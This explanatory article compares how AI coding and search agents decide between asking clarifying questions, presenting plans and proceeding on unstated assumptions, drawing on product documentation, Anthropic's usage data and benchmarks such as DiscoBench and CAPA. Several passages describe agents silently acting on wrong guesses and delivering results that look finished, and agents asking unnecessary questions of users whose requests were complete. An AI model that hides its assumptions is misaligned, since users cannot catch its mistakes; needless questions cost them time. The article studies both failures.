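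This leaves much of the decision to the user. OpenAI advises planning first when a task is "complex, ambiguous, or hard to describe well" (June 2026). But a manager who types "List our top customers" probably doesn't realize the request is ambiguous, or they would have said how to rank the customers. Cursor also automatically suggests Plan Mode when the user types keywords that indicate a complex task, but this request is unlikely to trigger the suggestion.

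It also matters whether an agent asks questions before or after it does research. Cursor's documentation lists questions first, while a reply to ForumDragon's post *Wish Cursor would ask more questions back* on the company's forum puts research first. An agent that asks first may ask about things it could have found in the code.

The third-party copy of Codex contains instructions that address both needs. A change titled *plan prompt* requires the agent to keep asking until the specification leaves no decisions open, including edge cases, testing and rollout. Taken literally, this would produce many questions not worth the user's time. By a later change, *plan mode*, the instructions required the agent to explore first and ask only about what it couldn't discover. That change also added a short summary for the user to approve before the agent drafts the full plan.

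A plan can reveal an assumption that the agent never thought to ask about. If the plan's first step is "rank customers by 2025 revenue", the manager can change this to orders. This works only if the plan mentions the ranking and the manager reads that line. If guessing the ranking wastes an average of 9 minutes of the manager's time, checking the plan saves at most 9 minutes on average, or half that if the manager overlooks the mistake half the time. A long plan takes more time to read and makes the mistake easier to overlook.

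### Proceeding on assumptions

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends the opposite default. Its starter prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, as published in June 2026, twice instructs the agent to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions and not end its turn with clarifying questions "unless truly blocked". The agent must still stop at once and ask if it notices unexpected changes to the files that it didn't make. If it keeps rereading or editing the same files without progress, it should end with a summary and any questions it needs answered. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.3-Codex.

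Being blocked is a poor test of whether an agent should ask a question. When the ranking is missing, the manager's agent can still rank by revenue and deliver a tidy list. Huang and colleagues likewise found that missing constraints rarely kept agents from finishing. An agent that follows this prompt will therefore tend to skip the questions whose absence is hardest to notice.

OpenAI optimized the prompt on its internal tests, partly for "bias for action", and says that in actual use "more clarification may be desirable". In a test where nobody replies, stopping to ask can only lower the score. A developer who copies the prompt into a product may therefore get an agent tuned to work without user replies, even though users are there to answer questions.

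The prompt doesn't fully cover stating assumptions either. It requires the agent to explain what it changed and why, but it mentions listing assumptions only for code reviews, so in other tasks the user may have to find them in the code. If the manager's agent wrote "I ranked by revenue, so let me know if you meant orders", the manager could catch the mistake in a few seconds.

Anthropic, by contrast, says in its study of agent autonomy that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. This doesn't establish that Claude asks more than OpenAI's models, because Anthropic is describing its training and OpenAI is describing a prompt for one kind of deployment. The reply on Cursor's forum cautions that asking depends mostly on the model and that the product doesn't guarantee it. The reply suggests a written project rule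 that tells the agent to ask when it can't verify something from the code.

The four designs catch different gaps:

| Design | What it can catch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before the work | Gaps visible in the request | Can interrupt users whose request was complete |
| Plan for approval | Any assumption written into the plan | The user has to read the plan carefully |
| Questions during the work | Gaps the agent discovers on the way | The work stops if the user has left |
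| Assumptions, stated at the end | Mistakes the user notices afterwards | The agent may already have acted on them |

A plan approved before six o'clock would probably work best for the manager's overnight job, because it shows the ranking while the manager is still there. For a quick list during the day, a stated assumption may be enough.

### What Claude Code's usage data show

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, gives some idea of how these designs work in practice. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for both:

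| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
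| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 percent of the stops were explicitly about vague or incomplete requests. The largest group, choices between approaches, probably mixes decisions that depended on the user's preferences with technical ones that the agent could have made. Most requests for credentials were presumably necessary, but the agent may have been able to run some of the diagnostic tests itself. The percentages therefore don't show how often the agent asked unnecessary questions.

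The interruptions are a partial measure of under-asking. New users interrupted about 5 percent of turns and experienced users about 9 percent. If 32 percent of interruptions in both groups supplied context or corrections, users did this in roughly 2 to 3 percent of all turns. In some of those turns the agent had made an ordinary mistake that no question would have prevented, but in others it probably should have asked.

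The true number of missed questions could be much higher, because users can interrupt only when they notice a problem. Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. If the manager's agent ranks the list the wrong way and nobody notices, the log shows a finished task with no question or interruption, just as it would for a success.

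Anthropic's researchers also can't read individual sessions, for privacy reasons. To estimate how often an agent should have asked a question but didn't, a company could randomly sample finished sessions in which the agent asked nothing and ask those users whether it had assumed something wrong. The company would also need to separate Plan Mode sessions from ordinary ones, since Anthropic acknowledges that the mode may have affected how often the agent asked.

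Most wrong guesses can probably be undone if someone notices them. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents on Anthropic's public API, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). An agent could ask before taking those actions without interrupting its user often.

### When search agents should ask

A research agent often can't tell what is missing from a request until it has searched. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench to test this. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, each require several searches in sequence. The researchers made 463 of the steps ambiguous or factually wrong and left the others clear.

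One question concerns an award-winning game by the studio Pathea, which has made two, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks which game is meant, the simulated user remembers the prize it won, which identifies *Sandrock*. If the agent picks *Portia* without asking, it can still find a publisher and continue, and its later searches give no sign that it has the wrong game.

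The agents received either a neutral prompt or a guided one that reminded them to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Tao and colleagues don't report the two error rates, but their accuracy figures, F1 scores and share of on-target questions imply approximate values. Here, a question that doesn't address the ambiguity counts as a failure to ask.

| Model | Missed, neutral | Missed, guided | Unnecessary, neutral | Unnecessary, guided | Correct answers, neutral | Correct answers, guided |
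|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 50% | about 37% | up to 8% | up to 12% | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | about 54% | about 38% | up to 4% | up to 11% | 43.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 67% | about 46% | up to 4% | up to 8% | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | about 91% | about 64% | up to 1% | up to 4% | 12.3% | 14.6% |

These agents mainly under-asked. The reminder reduced missed questions by more than it can have increased unnecessary ones, so it made the agents better at judging when to ask, as well as more willing to ask. But it didn't always improve the final answers. Claude Opus 4.7 asked at many more of the right steps but got two fewer final answers right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba have released newer models than those in the table.

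Tao and colleagues also found that raising Doubao's reasoning effort from medium to high increased the share of ambiguous steps it correctly asked about from 37.2 to 47.3 percent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found no such benefit with GPT-5.4-mini. Extra reasoning may help in DiscoBench because the agent can compare search results and notice when two candidates both fit, which is evidence of ambiguity.

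Agents detected factual errors more easily than descriptions that fit several things. A search for an invented country nickname returns no sensible results, whereas a search for "an award-winning game by Pathea" returns plausible ones.

On ambiguous steps that all nine models in this comparison reached, agents' average success rate was 93.4 percent when they searched and then asked, 56.5 percent when they guessed after at most three searches, and 51.9 percent when they guessed after more than three. Tao and colleagues conclude that agents often keep searching when they should ask. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't prove that the extra searches did harm, because agents probably search longer on harder steps. The success rate for asking is also higher because the user always has a clue that resolves the ambiguity.

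### Is a fixed opening question over-asking?

Some research products ask questions before they search. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user praises ChatGPT's deep research with o3, a 2025 model, for starting with a few quick clarifying questions. The user requests the same for Codex. A product that always asks such questions over-asks whenever the request is already complete.

Always asking first can still be a sensible policy for long research jobs. The user has just typed the request and is still at the screen, so a short question might take 1 minute, while a report on the wrong subject might waste 30. With those figures, always asking is better than never asking when more than about 3 percent of requests are incomplete, provided the question uncovers the gap. Gulati and colleagues also found that information about the goal tends to be most useful at the start, which is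 when the answer arrives.

The main argument against an opening question is that it can catch only what is visible at the start. "An award-winning game" looks vague, but it needs no clarification if the agent searches and finds that the studio has won only one award. In Trinh and colleagues' database tests, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about far fewer blockers when it couldn't open the database, which suggests that this problem can be large.

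Suppose 30 percent of research requests are incomplete, a question still takes 1 minute, and a wrong report still wastes 30. An agent that searches first and has Gemini 3.1 Pro's approximate error rates under the guided prompt loses an average of 3.6 minutes per request. A fixed opening question loses 1 minute every time, plus 30 minutes whenever it fails to uncover a gap. The fixed question loses less time only if it uncovers at least 71 percent of the gaps. DiscoBench can't show whether opening questions do this well, because no model asked before searching on more than 7 of the 146 ambiguous steps the models had in common.

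A fixed opening question is harder to justify in coding, because most Claude Code turns take under a minute and a user could often see the result and correct it in the time the question would take. The user who asked for opening questions in Codex wanted the agent to look briefly at the code first and ask only if something was unclear. This design is better for research too, since the agent can run a few searches while the user is still present, then ask about anything the searches don't settle and otherwise start work.

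### Remembering earlier answers

An agent that knows its user can avoid some questions. If the manager has meant revenue the last five times, asking again adds little. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (July 2026) with a benchmark called CAPA. They rewrote short programming tasks so that each simulated user was vague in a consistent way. For example, one user might always mean the same statistical method by "normalize". The agent received either no history or five earlier sessions in which the same user's intent had become clear, and then had up to eight turns to write correct code.

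Across 12 models, the history raised the share of tasks solved in the first reply by an average of 15.6 percentage points and the share eventually solved by an average of 6.8. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most on the first reply, from 24.3 to 60.3 percent. Xu and colleagues also gave three models sessions from other users, which contained no information about the current user's habits. The table shows the share of tasks solved in the first reply.

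| Model | No history | Other users' sessions | Same user's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |

Over 90 percent of GPT-5.5's improvement came from seeing any sessions, even another user's. The right user's history added the remaining 2 points, which is six tasks out of 300 and could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned something about the particular user, since the right history added 12 points. Both developers have since released newer models.

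GPT-5.5 may have learned from the other users' sessions what kind of task to expect and become more willing to write code immediately. The benchmark encourages this because a wrong attempt uses one turn, just as a question does. Xu and colleagues also count turns without separating questions from failed attempts, so some of the average reduction of 0.81 turns with history may have come from better first guesses instead of fewer questions.

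Xu and colleagues improved the results further by having a second model check the history before the agent replied. If the earlier sessions showed a consistent habit, the second model pointed the agent to the most informative session. Otherwise, it listed what remained unclear. This raised the share of tasks GPT-5.5 solved in its first reply from 31.0 to 44.3 percent, while the share it eventually solved barely changed. A general-purpose memory system, mem0, reached only 11.7 percent on first replies. They suggest that such systems store facts about a user but don't identify how the user resolves ambiguity.

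Users can also write down standing answers themselves. Codex reads instructions from files named AGENTS.md, and instructions in a project's folders override the general ones. A line defining "top customers" in such a file would settle the ranking for every later request, and the manager could correct it at any time.

A habit inferred from past sessions is riskier, because the agent may apply it where it doesn't fit. Every simulated user in CAPA kept the same habit, so the benchmark can't measure how often this happens. If the manager has always ranked by revenue but now wants to thank the most frequent buyers, those past sessions would make the agent more confident in the wrong list. The agent could still avoid asking by writing "ranked by revenue, as in your last five lists" at the top of its plan.
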